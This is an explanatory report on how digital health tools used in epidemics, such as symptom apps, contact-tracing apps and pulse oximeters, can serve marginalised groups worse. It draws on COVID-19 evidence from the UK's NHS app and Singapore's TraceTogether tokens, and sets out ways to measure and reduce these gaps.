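# Algorithmic bias in digital health tools during epidemics: how it harms marginalised groups and how to find and reduce it

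## How a digital health tool can serve some groups worse in an epidemic

Algorithmic bias in a health tool is a systematic difference, not justified by need, in how well the tool works for different groups or in what it gives them. Epidemics bring many digital health tools into use at once. Contact-tracing apps use a phone's Bluetooth or location signal to work out who has been near an infected person. Symptom apps and chatbots ask people how they feel and advise them to stay home, take a test or call a doctor. In home monitoring, a clinic remotely follows readings that patients take themselves, often with a pulse oximeter (a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin). Risk scores estimate how likely a person is to have the infection or to deteriorate. Location data from phones helps officials choose testing sites. Most of the evidence on how these tools treat different groups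 comes from the COVID-19 pandemic.

Marginalised groups have less power, income or access to services than others in their society, so which groups are marginalised varies by country. American studies deal mostly with Black and Latino people. The British paper *When Innovation Leaves People Behind* (Dambha-Miller, Smith and Michels, 2026) lists disabled people, ethnic minorities, rural and homeless people, and sexual and gender minorities as groups with poorer access to care. For India, *Algorithmic bias in public health AI* (Joseph, 2025) adds marginalised castes, and women and older people without phones. A buyer in India who copies an American check for gaps between Black and White patients will therefore not detect gaps between castes. Marginalised groups can also be large, as in Latin America, where more than half the population identifies as Indigenous, Afro-descendant or of mixed ancestry,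 according to *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* (Barbosa da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues, 2026).

### One app, from idea to use

Suppose a health ministry orders a symptom app a few weeks into an epidemic of a new respiratory virus. Users enter their symptoms each day, and some add an oximeter reading. A model uses these entries to estimate each user's risk of infection. If the risk is above a set threshold, the app tells the user to isolate and offers a test.

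The ministry wants to know who is infected, but a phone can record a test result, not the infection itself. The test result therefore becomes the label, the quantity the model learns to predict. In *Early detection of COVID-19 in the UK using self-reported symptoms*, Canas, Sudre and colleagues (2021) trained a model on test results that users had typed into the COVID Symptom Study app, which the company ZOE built with King's College London and Massachusetts General Hospital. Such entries contain errors. For *Association of social distancing and face mask use with risk of COVID-19*, reviewers compared the entries of 235 users with medical records, which confirmed 77% of the reported positives and 97% of the reported negatives.

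A larger problem is that only some people get a test. Canas and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of being offered one in the UK depended strongly on the health service's official list of symptoms, and also on occupation. People whose illness began with symptoms not on the list were less likely to enter the data.

Many developers of clinical models record everyone without a test as negative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines how this affects a model when some groups are tested less than others. For example, two districts might each have 1,000 people with the same symptoms, 100 of whom are infected. If 80% of people get a test in the first district and 40% in the second, the data will show about 80 positives in the first and 40 in the second. A model that can tell the districts apart, by postcode or anything correlated with it, learns that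 the same symptoms carry half the risk in the second. The app then sends fewer people in that district for tests, so the next round of data contains even fewer positives from it.

Unequal testing does not always create a performance gap between groups. Chang and colleagues show that if both groups have the same mix of characteristics, and those characteristics predict the disease equally well in both, the model cannot distinguish the groups and ranks patients equally well in each. Under some simplifying assumptions, there is also no gap when the undertested group is at lower risk. The main concern is undertesting of a group at higher risk, which is common in an epidemic.

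The model learns from past examples, called training data, which come from whoever installed the app. Fry, Hollinghurst and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time spatial health surveillance*, describe the 4.2 million people in the UK who had registered with the COVID Symptom Study app by November 2020. Of these, 22.0% lived in the least deprived fifth of areas and 10.2% in the most deprived fifth. The records listed 67.1% as White and 0.4% as Black, but 28.4% had no recorded ethnicity, so the true make-up is uncertain. Bowyer, Varsavsky and colleagues (2020), in *Geo-social gradients in predicted COVID-19 prevalence in Great Britain*, used data from nearly two million of the app's users to estimate that infection was most common in urban and more deprived areas. The app's coverage, the share of a group that it captures, was therefore low in the most deprived areas, where the disease was common.

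Low coverage of a group damages a model mainly when that group's illness looks different from everyone else's, as it sometimes did with COVID-19. Canas and colleagues found that loss of smell, the most useful early sign overall, became less useful with age and was not a relevant sign in people over 80. Their model detected 76% of infections among users who did not work in health care and 63% among health workers. They did not analyse ethnicity, so we cannot tell from their results whether the model served Black or Asian users worse.

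Bias can also enter through measurement. Pulse oximeters tend to read too high on darker skin, and Barbosa da Silva and colleagues warn that the problem may be greater in Latin America and the Caribbean, which import most of their medical devices and do not calibrate them locally. Written questions can cause a similar problem. If the invented app asks "Are your lips blue?", it will work less well for some users. The NHS's *using meningitis pictures and video on 111 online*, about England's online triage service, notes that this sign can look different or be harder to spot on brown or black skin.

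Someone then has to set the threshold, the score at which the app acts. Using three days of symptoms, the Canas model caught 95% of infected users and wrongly flagged 69% of the others at one threshold, but caught 59% and wrongly flagged 15% at another. The data alone can't settle which is better, and governments seem to have chosen very differently. When researchers entered the same 52 simulated patients into national symptom checkers, Singapore's referred 88% to medical care, England's 44% and the American one 38%, according to LBC's *Covid symptom checkers failed to identify severe cases*. If a model underestimates risk in one group, more of that group's infected members fall below the threshold, even when it is the same for all users.

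The problems above affect people who have the app, but many people lack a device that can run it. Delgado, de Manuel and colleagues (2022), in *Bias in algorithms of AI systems developed for COVID-19*, cite estimates that 80% of people in the United States had a suitable mobile device, compared with 65% in Russia and 45% in Brazil. People who own a device may still not use digital health tools. Okwei (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, describes a survey of lower-income American communities in which 96% of adults owned a smartphone but only about 30% had ever used remote monitoring.

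An alert helps users only as far as they can act on it. A cleaner with no sick pay and a programmer who works from home may get the same correct instruction to isolate, but the cleaner can't afford to follow it. Support after an alert can narrow gaps between groups. Okwei reports a study by Mooney and colleagues in which automated symptom monitoring, combined with follow-up by clinicians, left patients with fewer symptoms than usual care did, and non-White and lower-income patients benefited most.

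### Bias in the model, exclusion by design, unequal care

These faults need different repairs. A skewed label, thin training data or a faulty sensor biases the model, so two equally sick users get different scores. Requiring a recent smartphone or offering the app in only one language excludes people by design, even if the model is perfect. Distant test sites and a lack of sick pay make the care around the tool unequal. A woman without a phone needs one before a retrained model can help her, and she may also need an oximeter that reads accurately on her skin.

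Shutting people out of an app can also bias its later versions. Developers usually improve an app with data from its users, and Dambha-Miller and colleagues point out that the most engaged groups therefore shape each new version. People whom the first release shut out are then missing from the data used to train and test the second, so a developer can report equal accuracy across all users without knowing how accurate the app is for those people.

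### The basic error measures

Bias in the model is the part a developer can measure from the tool's own records, provided the true outcomes are known. The invented counts below are for 1,000 users from each of two groups, all of whom had a reliable test.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, and the app flagged them | 80 | 100 |
| Infected, and the app missed them | 20 | 100 |
| Not infected, but the app flagged them | 90 | 40 |
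| Not infected, and the app did not flag them | 810 | 760 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80% | 50% |
| **False negative rate** | 20% | 50% |
| **False positive rate** | 10% | 5% |
| Average risk the model predicted | 10% | 10% |
| Share actually infected | 10% | 20% |

Sensitivity is the share of infected people whom the tool correctly flags: 80 of 100 in group A, 100 of 200 in group B. The false negative rate is the share it misses, which is one minus sensitivity. The false positive rate is the share of uninfected people whom it wrongly flags, 90 of 900 in group A and 40 of 800 in group B. Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. The model is well calibrated on average for group A. For group B it predicts half the true risk. (A proper check repeats the comparison at each level of predicted risk, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in an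 average.)

The app gives the right answer for 89% of group A and 86% of group B, but it is two and a half times as likely to miss an infected person in group B as one in group A. Overall accuracy hides this difference because most users are uninfected, and the app is slightly less likely to wrongly identify uninfected people in group B as infected than those in group A.

Which error matters more depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If they get a free test, the harm falls on the people in group B whom the tool misses. If they have to isolate for ten days without pay, a high false positive rate may be the worse injustice.

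### Why epidemics make it worse

Developers work fast in an epidemic. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. The COVID Symptom Study app came out on 24 March, and by 29 March more than 1.6 million people had downloaded it, according to *Rapid implementation of mobile technology for real-time epidemiology of COVID-19*. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Web-Based COVID-19 Symptom Checkers* found ten free checkers through a Google search in the first days of April. On such a schedule, developers probably had no time for a subgroup audit, which tests a tool's errors separately for each group.

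Institutions in a hurry may also reuse old tools for new purposes. *Does "AI" stand for augmenting inequality in the era of covid-19 healthcare?* (Leslie, 2021) describes how the US prison system used a tool built to predict reoffending to choose which inmates to release to home confinement. The tool had shown racial bias, so Black inmates were more likely to remain in prison. At the time, the country's five largest known outbreaks were in correctional institutions.

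Early in an epidemic, tests are scarce and do not go where the illness is. In the app's early data, some areas with few suspicious symptoms had higher rates of testing, while some with many symptoms appeared to need more tests. A model trained on such results will partly reflect where tests were done rather than where people were ill.

The disease and people's behaviour also change while the tool is in use, which causes distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. Among users with three days of symptoms in the Canas study, the share testing positive rose from 1.9% in the training period (late April to mid-October 2020) to 13.3% in the test period, the following six weeks. The model still appeared able to tell infected from uninfected users, but a model can rank people correctly while greatly underestimating their risks. Behaviour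 can shift within a day. In Japan, Hisada and colleagues found that news of a local case set off a burst of COVID-19 searches nearby, which distorts any system that uses search data to detect outbreaks.

Errors in a tool's scores matter more when care is rationed. If a hospital has ten beds and gives them to the ten patients with the highest scores, whether a patient gets one depends on everyone else's score as well as her own. For this reason, Chang and colleagues measure how often a sick person from one group ranks above a healthy person from the other, then compare that with the rate when the groups are swapped. A model can rank people well within each group and still place one group too low on the combined list. Even an accurate score can do harm. If officials favour patients with the best chance of survival, and the score counts diabetes or heart disease against them, groups in which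 poverty has already made those illnesses common are less likely to get beds.

### The warnings of 2020 to 2022

In a March 2021 analysis in *The BMJ*, Leslie traced bias to discrimination already recorded in health data, to datasets that leave people out, and to human choices in design and use. Leslie warned of a "triple punch" in which biased models would fail groups already in poorer health, in life-and-death decisions, during an epidemic that was already killing them at higher rates. In Britain, death rates from COVID-19 in more deprived areas were more than double those elsewhere. The article describes a risk, and much of its evidence of bias came from older tools, such as an American care-management algorithm that used cost as a proxy for illness. Its most direct evidence from the pandemic was a review by Wynants and colleagues, which concerned the general quality of models. They reviewed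 more than 100 COVID-19 prediction models and recommended none of them for medical practice.

In July 2022, Delgado and colleagues published a scoping review, which surveys the existing literature on a topic. From 1,054 articles they kept 20 that discussed bias in AI systems for COVID-19 triage, risk prediction or contact tracing. The main source of bias described in these articles was how people had collected and combined data. For example, Sáez and colleagues had sorted patients from several countries into six types by severity, but the types followed the country of origin. Two came from Chinese data and four from Philippine data, and officials had gathered the two sets of data differently.

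Half of the review's 20 articles were narrative reviews and 13 dealt only with contact tracing, so the review shows what scholars were worried about but does not estimate how many tools were biased, or by how much. None of the articles examined gender as a source of bias, and those on triage rarely considered income, housing or working conditions.

More evidence has been published since then, but it is uneven. Okwei (2026) surveyed 29 sources and found the evidence strongest on barriers to access and on tools that perform worse for some groups, and thin on generative AI, the technology behind current chatbots. In *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) gave three widely used checkers the same four cases, changing only the patient's sex, and found that this changed the output of all three.

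## Finding out who cannot or will not use an app

A developer can measure a tool's errors only among its users. To find the people it leaves out, researchers have to start from the whole population and count how many drop out at each stage before the tool can help them. Researchers have done this in detail for the NHS COVID-19 app, which the health service launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020 for people aged 16 and over. If a user entered a positive test and agreed to share the result, the app told other users who had been in close contact with that person to isolate. Scotland and Northern Ireland had their own similar apps.

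### Counting the losses stage by stage

In late November 2020, Understanding Society, a long-running study of UK households, asked its members about their phones and the app. Interviewers also telephoned some people in homes where nobody regularly went online, whom a web survey would have missed. From 11,801 responses, Vine, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Selectivity of digital trace data*, estimated that:

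- 83% of adults had a smartphone;
- 74% had one that could run the app;
- 44% had downloaded the app;
- 36% kept tracing on, either all the time or whenever they left home.

Among adults, 26% had no phone that could run the app, 30% had a phone that could but did not install the app, and 8% installed it but did not use it consistently.

Vine and colleagues measured who dropped out by subtracting each group's share of the whole sample from its share of the downloaders. People over 75 made up 11.5% of the sample but 3.3% of the downloaders, a bias of −8.2 percentage points. Vine and colleagues call the biases "generally moderate" because few were larger than that and the biggest was about 11 points.

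This measure makes gaps look small when the group is small. A group that makes up 8% of the population can't have a bias worse than −8 points, even if none of its members install the app. Each group's uptake is more useful for someone planning a tool. It equals overall uptake multiplied by the group's share of downloaders and divided by its share of the population. For people over 75 that is 43.5% × 3.3 ÷ 11.5, or about 12%. The table applies the same conversion to other groups, and its figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

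| | Had a phone that could run the app | Installed the app | Installed it, among those with such a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 74% | 44% | 59% |
| Aged 45 or under | 93% | 54% | 58% |
| Over 75 | 21% | 12% | 61% |
| Degree | 84% | 54% | 64% |
| No qualifications | 26% | 11% | 43% |
| Highest-income fifth | 89% | 56% | 63% |
| Lowest-income fifth | 49% | 25% | 51% |
| White | 73% | 44% | 61% |
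| All other ethnic groups | 85% | 37% | 44% |

The age gap in installation arose almost entirely because older people were less likely to have a suitable phone. Those who had one installed the app about as often as younger people did, so a campaign to persuade older people to install it would have achieved little. People from minority ethnic groups were more likely than White people to have a suitable phone, probably because they are younger on average, but much less likely to install the app on it. People with little education or income were less likely to have a suitable phone, and less likely to install the app if they had one. The widest gap was by internet use. About 4% of people who never went online installed the app.

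Adding a new function to an existing health app would not necessarily close the gap in app use between richer and poorer people. *Differences in Use of a Patient Portal Across Sociodemographic Groups* examined the general NHS App, which patients in England use to order prescriptions and see their records. Registration rates were 34% lower in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived.

Some people install an app but don't use it fully or follow its instructions, and the app's records show part of this. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) found that between 71% and 88% of active users had tracing switched on, with the share mostly falling over the first year. It also estimated that only 40% to 55% of users who recorded a positive test agreed to let the app warn their contacts. *Public Adoption of and Trust in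 the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) reported a December 2020 survey of 1,001 people, in which only 30 of the 66 users whom the app had told to isolate said they had followed the instruction entirely.

The records also suggest that surveys overstate uptake. In mid-December 2020 the app had 13.5 million active users, or 29% of those old enough to use it, whereas 44% of adults had told the Understanding Society survey they had downloaded it. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the records leave out phones that were off or offline that day and the survey included Scotland and Northern Ireland. But the difference is large, so a planner should probably treat 36% consistent use as an upper estimate.

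### Why studies disagree about ethnic gaps

Vine and colleagues' data imply a gap of about seven points between White adults and everyone else. *One year of digital contact tracing* (Al-Haboubi, Exley and colleagues, 2023) found much wider gaps, using seven surveys of smartphone users in England and Wales between October 2020 and September 2021. In the general sample, the share with the app stayed between 47% and 52%. The team also recruited a separate sample from six minority ethnic groups. Among Pakistani respondents, uptake was 33% at launch and fell to 22% in March 2021, according to *'Use it or lose it' secret to future pandemic app success*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where the team worked. Of the six groups, only Indian respondents ever passed 50%.

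Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers group people. Vine and colleagues put everyone who was not White into one category, where high uptake among Indian people can offset low uptake among Pakistani people. Al-Haboubi and colleagues compared the groups with one another, after adjusting for age, education, trust in government information and other factors. A Pakistani respondent's odds of having the app were 0.24 times those of an Indian respondent. If half of the Indian respondents had it, about 19% of otherwise similar Pakistani respondents would. The odds were also lower for Bangladeshi respondents (0.49 times those of Indian respondents) and Black African respondents (0.55 times).

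Dividing a sample into finer groups leaves fewer people in each. Only 321 people in the minority sample answered all seven surveys, and about 68 of them were Pakistani. The fall from 33% to 22% is therefore a difference of about seven people and could be due to chance. The gap between 22% and the general sample's 47% that month is too large to be due to chance, but the sample may not represent British Pakistanis well. The researchers recruited from an online panel of English speakers and could not weight the results, because no figures exist on smartphone ownership by ethnic group. In addition, 73% of the minority sample had been through higher education, compared with 58% of the general sample. Uptake tends to be higher among more educated people, so true uptake may have been even lower.

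Uptake figures also depend on who is counted in the denominator. In May 2020 the government tested an earlier version of the app on the Isle of Wight. The 56,231 downloads there equalled 40% of the island's population, or about 60% of adults with a compatible phone, according to NHS Test and Trace's *NHS COVID-19 app* (2021). In a household survey, 87% of the smartphone owners who responded said they had downloaded it. Any of these figures could be reported as uptake. The choice of whom to count can even reverse a finding. Dowthwaite and colleagues surveyed people online, none older than 75, and found that those aged 65 and over were slightly more likely than younger people to have the app on their phones. Their survey could not reach older people without internet access, some of whom Understanding Society had interviewed by telephone.

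The timing of a survey also affects its result, because people delete apps. In Dowthwaite and colleagues' survey, 42% of minority ethnic respondents had the app, compared with 50% of White respondents. Including those who had deleted it, the figures were 56% and 58%. About three quarters of the gap therefore opened after installation, because 14% of minority ethnic respondents had deleted the app, nearly twice the White rate. The survey had only 115 minority ethnic respondents, but in the tracker survey's general sample, people from minority ethnic groups also had higher odds of uninstalling the app (roughly four times, with a wide margin of error from 1.7 to 11.5).

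To get a usable answer, a health ministry should therefore count named groups separately, use the same denominator for every percentage and repeat the count after launch. About 400 randomly chosen respondents per group would give a margin of error of plus or minus five percentage points. None of these surveys had close to 400 Pakistani respondents who answered throughout.

### Why low uptake costs a group more than its share

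The app can trace a contact only if both people have it running. Suppose a share *u* of people use it and everyone meets at random. Each person in a contact then has a chance *u* of being a user, so the app covers *u*² of contacts. With 36% uptake it covers about 13% of contacts, and with 22% about 5%.

Those two uptake figures are not directly comparable, however, because one is the share of all adults who kept tracing on and the other is the share of Pakistani smartphone users who had the app installed. The tracker survey allows a fairer comparison. In March 2021, uptake was 47% in the general sample and 22% among Pakistani respondents, a ratio of about two to one. Squaring those figures gives 22% of contacts against 5%, a ratio of more than four to one.

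For a single group, squaring uptake also assumes that its members mostly meet each other. If a Pakistani user's contacts were drawn at random from all smartphone users, 47% of them would have the app, and it would cover about 10% of the group's contacts (0.22 × 0.47). The group's coverage would then be reduced only in proportion to its lower uptake. The true figure is probably between 5% and 10%, and is closer to 5% when a larger share of people's contacts are family and neighbours from the same group.

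App users also tend to know other app users. Burgio, Steinegger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of homophily on digital proximity tracing*, describe this with a mixing parameter α, which is 1 when people meet at random and 0 when users meet only users. The share of contacts in which both people have the app is then

*u* × [1 − α(1 − *u*)]

which equals *u*² when α is 1 and rises to *u* when α is 0. They cite Swiss data in which about 70% of users' contacts also had the app, although national uptake was only 20%. That corresponds to an α of about 0.38, and to an app that covers 14% of contacts rather than 4%.

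The extra coverage goes entirely to users. With this much clustering, only about 7.5% of a Swiss non-user's contacts had the app, compared with 20% under random mixing, so fewer of the people around a non-user would get a warning before passing the virus on. In Burgio and colleagues' model, clustering reduces total infections when uptake is low, because users scattered thinly through the population protect almost nobody. When uptake is high enough to nearly end an epidemic, an even spread of users works better and also protects non-users. The model optimistically assumes that a user infected by another user infects nobody. Most countries had low uptake, so clustering probably made their apps more effective overall but gave little protection to communities where few people had one.

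### People who cannot use the app and people who distrust it

Vine and colleagues asked 4,508 people with an iPhone or Android phone why they had not downloaded the app, and let them give several reasons. The most common reason, given by 33%, was that they were already taking precautions or using another method. Respondents also cited concerns about privacy or about trust in the government or companies (24%), doubts about the app's information or reliability (24%) and not having got around to it (17%). Practical obstacles were less common: 10% said their phone was too old, 10% had no storage space and 5% did not know how to download or use the app.

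This question went only to people with a smartphone, so it left out most of those who could not take part. Horvath, Banducci and colleagues (2022), in *Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology*, surveyed 2,500 adults in England and found that 36% of non-users said they had no suitable device. Some of them may have been wrong, so even this figure may include people who could have used the app if they had had better information.

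The distinction matters because people who cannot use an app may trust it more than those who can. On the Isle of Wight, 66% of people aged 70 and over were confident that the app would keep their data secure, compared with 49% of those aged 16 to 34. People with no qualifications were also more confident than graduates. Yet the oldest and the least qualified smartphone owners were less likely than others to report downloading it. Reassuring them about privacy would help little. They need an app that runs on older phones, help with installing it, or an alternative that needs no smartphone, such as a wearable token or a telephone service.

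Privacy was a leading reason for refusal among people who could install the app. In the tracker survey, 40% of those who had not tried to download it at the start said they were worried about privacy, although this fell to 24% after a year. On the Isle of Wight, 74% of respondents wrongly believed that the app collected their location. Horvath and colleagues also found that some non-users were mistaken about who could see the data.

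It is less clear whether distrust explains the ethnic gap. LSHTM's researchers suggest that lower trust in government among ethnic minorities partly explains it. Trust did matter within their minority sample, where people with no trust in the government's COVID-19 information had 0.29 times the odds of having the app, compared with those who had a fair amount. But the difference between Pakistani and Indian respondents remained after the researchers adjusted for this kind of trust, so something else must contribute. Dowthwaite and colleagues found that White and minority respondents did not differ significantly in their trust in the government. Minority respondents trusted the NHS slightly less, and technology companies and private contractors somewhat more. They were also more worried about how the app would use their data, more often frustrated by its notifications and more likely to have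 installed it because their job required it. These experiences would fit with the high rate of deletion.

Trust can also fall after launch. *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* (Exley, Boadu and colleagues, 2026) extended the tracker survey to December 2021 and grouped respondents by how strongly they supported the app. The share in supportive groups fell from 56% to 29% over 15 months. Supporters tended to have more trust in the government's ability to control the virus. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the statistical method redefined the groups in each round, but most people who changed groups became less supportive. Installations barely changed during the first year, which suggests that many people left the app on their phones, so a ministry that tracked only downloads would not have noticed the loss of support.

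There is less evidence on how to persuade people who refuse. Explaining the privacy protections may put some people off. Al-Haboubi and colleagues cite research from Mexico in which addressing privacy concerns made people less willing to download an app, possibly by reminding them to worry. Publishing evidence that the app works may help more, since Horvath and colleagues found that people who saw no transparent evidence of this were more likely to stop using it. Making the app useful day to day also raises installations. Active users reached 18 million in July 2021, after some venues had to record visitors' details and the app offered an easy way to check in. In Wales, where venues never had to display check-in codes, only 35% of smartphone users had the app that September, compared with 52% in London and southern England. But someone who installs an app to get into a pub may not leave tracing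 on, and minority respondents were already more likely to feel that they had no choice.

### Infections averted, and where

The app prevented infections, so the people it missed went without a benefit. Kendall and colleagues estimate that contact tracing through the app averted about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths in its first year. They multiplied the number of alerts by the share of alerted people who were infected, the part of the infectious period that remained before those people would otherwise have found out, the reduction in their risky contacts, and the number of later infections each prevented case would have caused. Because data on behaviour after an alert were scarce, they assumed that users cut risky contacts by 60% before the Delta variant arrived and by 40% afterwards. Under other plausible assumptions, the estimate ranges from 450,000 to 1.4 million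 cases and from 4,600 to 13,000 deaths.

*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant and colleagues, 2021) gives two estimates of the cases averted in the app's first three months. SPS, an NHS advice service on medicines, reports these as 284,000 from modelling and 594,000 from a comparison of matched neighbouring local authorities. The higher figure could be inflated if areas with more users had fewer cases for other reasons, such as more cautious residents. Further evidence that the app itself made a difference comes from late October 2020, when an update nearly tripled the number of alerts per infected user and the estimated effect on cases rose by a similar factor, between 2.4 and 2.8.

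Kendall and colleagues found considerable differences between local authorities in both app uptake and the percentage of cases averted. They attribute the differences in cases averted to uptake, how many users reported positive tests and agreed to warn others, clustering among users, and how common infection was. In the 2021 analysis, each extra percentage point of uptake cut cases by 0.8% or 2.3%, depending on the method. If that held across a wider range, an area with uptake ten points below its neighbour's would have missed a reduction in cases of very roughly 8% to 21%.

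The app did not record personal characteristics, so it is unknown how the benefit was distributed across ethnic or income groups. Kendall and colleagues estimated the deaths averted by applying England's average death rates to the averted cases. They assumed that users and the people those users would have gone on to infect resembled the whole population, but acknowledge that this is unlikely for short chains of infection, which stay close to the users. By the same conversion as in the table, about 31% of people in poor or fair health had installed the app, compared with 50% of those in excellent health. Where chains were short, the app would therefore have disproportionately prevented infections among people at lower risk of dying.

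## Designing with the people who would be left out

Co-design gives people at risk of exclusion a share in decisions about an app before its launch, such as which phones it runs on, what it asks for at registration, and who can see the data. In ordinary user testing, people only try a product and comment on it. Surveys of users and non-users show who dropped out after a launch, but by then developers have already made most of the choices that kept people out.

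### From a list of groups to a list of changes

Developers can start with an exercise from Kalla's *Could your digital health breakthrough deepen inequity?* (2025), listing the groups most likely to benefit from a tool and those it might leave out, then noting the barriers each group faces, such as cost, low literacy or lack of trust. For the health ministry's hypothetical symptom app, the second list might include people over 75, blind people, people who have difficulty reading, speakers of minority languages and undocumented migrants. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The data divide* (2021), based on a telephone survey of 2,023 British adults, adds that developers should recruit people who have chosen not to use similar tools as well as people who use them.

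Each group needs its own testers. Suppose a fault affects 30% of people who use a screen reader (software that reads the display aloud), and one user in 50 has one. If 48 testers are drawn at random from all users, the chance that any of them will meet the fault is only about 25%. With six testers who all use screen readers, the chance is 88% (1 − 0.7⁶). WHO's *Equity across the regulation, implementation and evaluation of digital health* (2026), a scoping review of 154 publications, likewise recommends studying the needs of disadvantaged groups separately from those of the general population. It also suggests meeting in community spaces and giving members of these groups leading roles.

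Participants need pay, or the panel will consist of people who can afford to work for nothing. Eight groups of six people, each paid £25 an hour for three two-hour sessions, would cost £7,200. Interpreters, travel, childcare and staff might make that ten times as much. It would still be only 0.2% of the £35 million that England spent on the NHS COVID-19 app, a figure given by Mevsimler (2023), in *Answers in the App Store?*

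Before the first session, the developer and the panel should write down which decisions the panel can make, which it can only advise on, and who must explain why if its advice is rejected. A panel might decide the wording of an alert and whether to ask for an identity number at registration, but only advise on how long the ministry keeps records.

The first prototype can be a set of paper screens, which can reveal confusing questions before anyone writes code. Developers should test later versions with people who use the oldest phones the app supports, a screen reader or a weak connection, and with people who have low literacy in each language. Testers should attempt the whole task, from entering symptoms to booking a test, while the developer records where each person gets stuck. Automated checks against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, can detect poor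 colour contrast or images without text descriptions, but they can't measure whether a frightened person understands the advice.

Finally, the developer publishes each problem, the group that raised it, and what changed as a result or why nothing changed. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the developer co-designed the tool or only ran a few focus groups.

### Six choices that decide who can take part

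An app that needs a recent operating system excludes people with old phones, and any app excludes people without a smartphone. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, disabled people were among the most likely to lack either a smartphone or broadband. Supporting older systems means more versions to test and repair. A website or text-message service works on more phones, but it cannot use Bluetooth in the background to record who was nearby.

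Data charges deter people on prepaid plans. Phone companies can exempt a health app from charges, and libraries or clinics can offer free internet access, but somebody else has to pay. WHO found little robust research on whether schemes to widen digital access work. An app can also wait for free Wi-Fi before uploading data, though this delays warnings.

An app that relies on written text excludes people who can't read, and if it is in only one language, it also excludes people who don't read that language. Translations have to be updated throughout an epidemic because official advice keeps changing. If the advice changes every fortnight, an app in eight languages needs about 180 translations a year, each checked by a fluent speaker. Either the translated versions lag behind or everyone waits for them. Recorded speech helps people with low literacy, but the developer has to record it again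 after every change.

Identity checks exclude people without identity documents. In Singapore, anyone collecting a contact-tracing token for a relative had to bring the relative's government-issued identity card, according to Smart Nation (2020), the government's digital office. Dropping the check lets more people take part, but officials may be unable to reach an exposed person by name or, as with the NHS COVID-19 app, to find out which groups benefited. A separate, voluntary survey can recover some of this information.

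People who fear the police or immigration authorities avoid digital health tools that share data with them. An undocumented migrant who suspects that a test result could reach immigration officials has good reason not to use the app, and a reassuring privacy notice may not change that. WHO lists fear of surveillance and data misuse among the main barriers for minority groups. A legal ban on any use outside health care would address the fear, but investigators would lose evidence, sometimes in serious cases.

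WHO also considers a non-digital route essential. Britain, for example, issued paper vaccine passes alongside digital ones. But two systems cost more than one. In *Digitalisation for Seniors*, an opposition speech in Singapore's parliament, Giam (2023) argued that running manual and digital services in parallel forever would cancel the productivity gains, and that staff should instead help older people use the digital service. That would help someone who struggles with passwords, but not someone with no phone. Singapore's government now describes its approach as digital first but not digital only, and keeps telephone lines and service counters open, according to MDDI, its digital ministry.

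### Singapore's tokens

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a Bluetooth contact-tracing app, on 20 March 2020. In *TraceTogether Programme*, Balakrishnan (2020) told parliament that 1.5 million people had downloaded it voluntarily by early June. On 28 June the government began giving a small wearable token to older people who were not online. According to GovTech's *Improving TraceTogether through community engagement* (2020), the first recipients, who numbered nearly 10,000, were also physically frail, lived alone or lacked family support.

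MDDI's *Seniors To Receive First Batch Of TraceTogether Tokens* (2020) describes a device that exchanged Bluetooth signals with other tokens and with phones running the app, and kept an encrypted record of close contacts for up to 25 days. It had no satellite positioning or internet connection and did not need charging, so the holder needed no phone plan or digital skills. But the token could not receive warnings, so an official had to contact any holder who had been exposed. If a holder became infected, staff had to retrieve the data from the token itself.

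MDDI's *TraceTogether & SafeEntry To Be Enhanced* (2020) reports that close to 90% of the first recipients surveyed found the token convenient to carry, and more than 70% said they took it out with them most of the time. National distribution began on 14 September, starting in areas with many older residents. By 29 October, 562,000 people had collected one, according to MOH's *Effectiveness and utilisation of TraceTogether*.

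The government also planned to require the app or token for entry to public places. Cinemas were to start checking on 26 October, with a grace period until 16 November, but one member of parliament pointed out that some of his constituents could not collect a token until 14 December. Under those dates, people without smartphones who were still waiting for a token would have been turned away. Mothership (2020) reported that the government then said it would not apply the rule at venues until everyone had had the chance to collect a token.

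Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, interviewed 4,097 citizens and permanent residents at a large public hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. In early July, 60% of men aged 50 or under used TraceTogether, compared with 24% of women over 50. By mid-February, more than 90% of people over 50 used it, compared with 80% to 90% of younger adults. Among people willing to use it, 68% of women over 50 preferred the TraceTogether token, about twice the share among younger adults.

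The token probably helped to reverse the age gap, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the upcoming entry rule. The early percentages are also based on only 40 men and 34 women. A few respondents found the token too bulky, some small shops could not scan it, and one 68-year-old complained that the app's opening page was in English, although the app came in eight languages.

Chow, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore*, give final figures for February 2022, when the system had 5.95 million users, including visitors. About 725,000 (12%) used only a token, 1.48 million used only the app, and 3.75 million used both. Most tokens had therefore gone to people who also had the app.

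The programme cost about S$180 million, mostly for tokens, according to MOH's *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026). If tokens made up between half and all of that sum, they cost S$20 to S$40 for each person who had one, or S$125 to S$250 for each person who relied on a token alone. Short battery life added to the cost. The government had estimated that batteries would last six to nine months, but they lasted four to six on average, and it had replaced 2.9 million tokens by September 2021, according to Teo's *TraceTogether Token Replacement* (2021). Each replacement also required a trip to a community centre or vending machine, which is harder for frail people.

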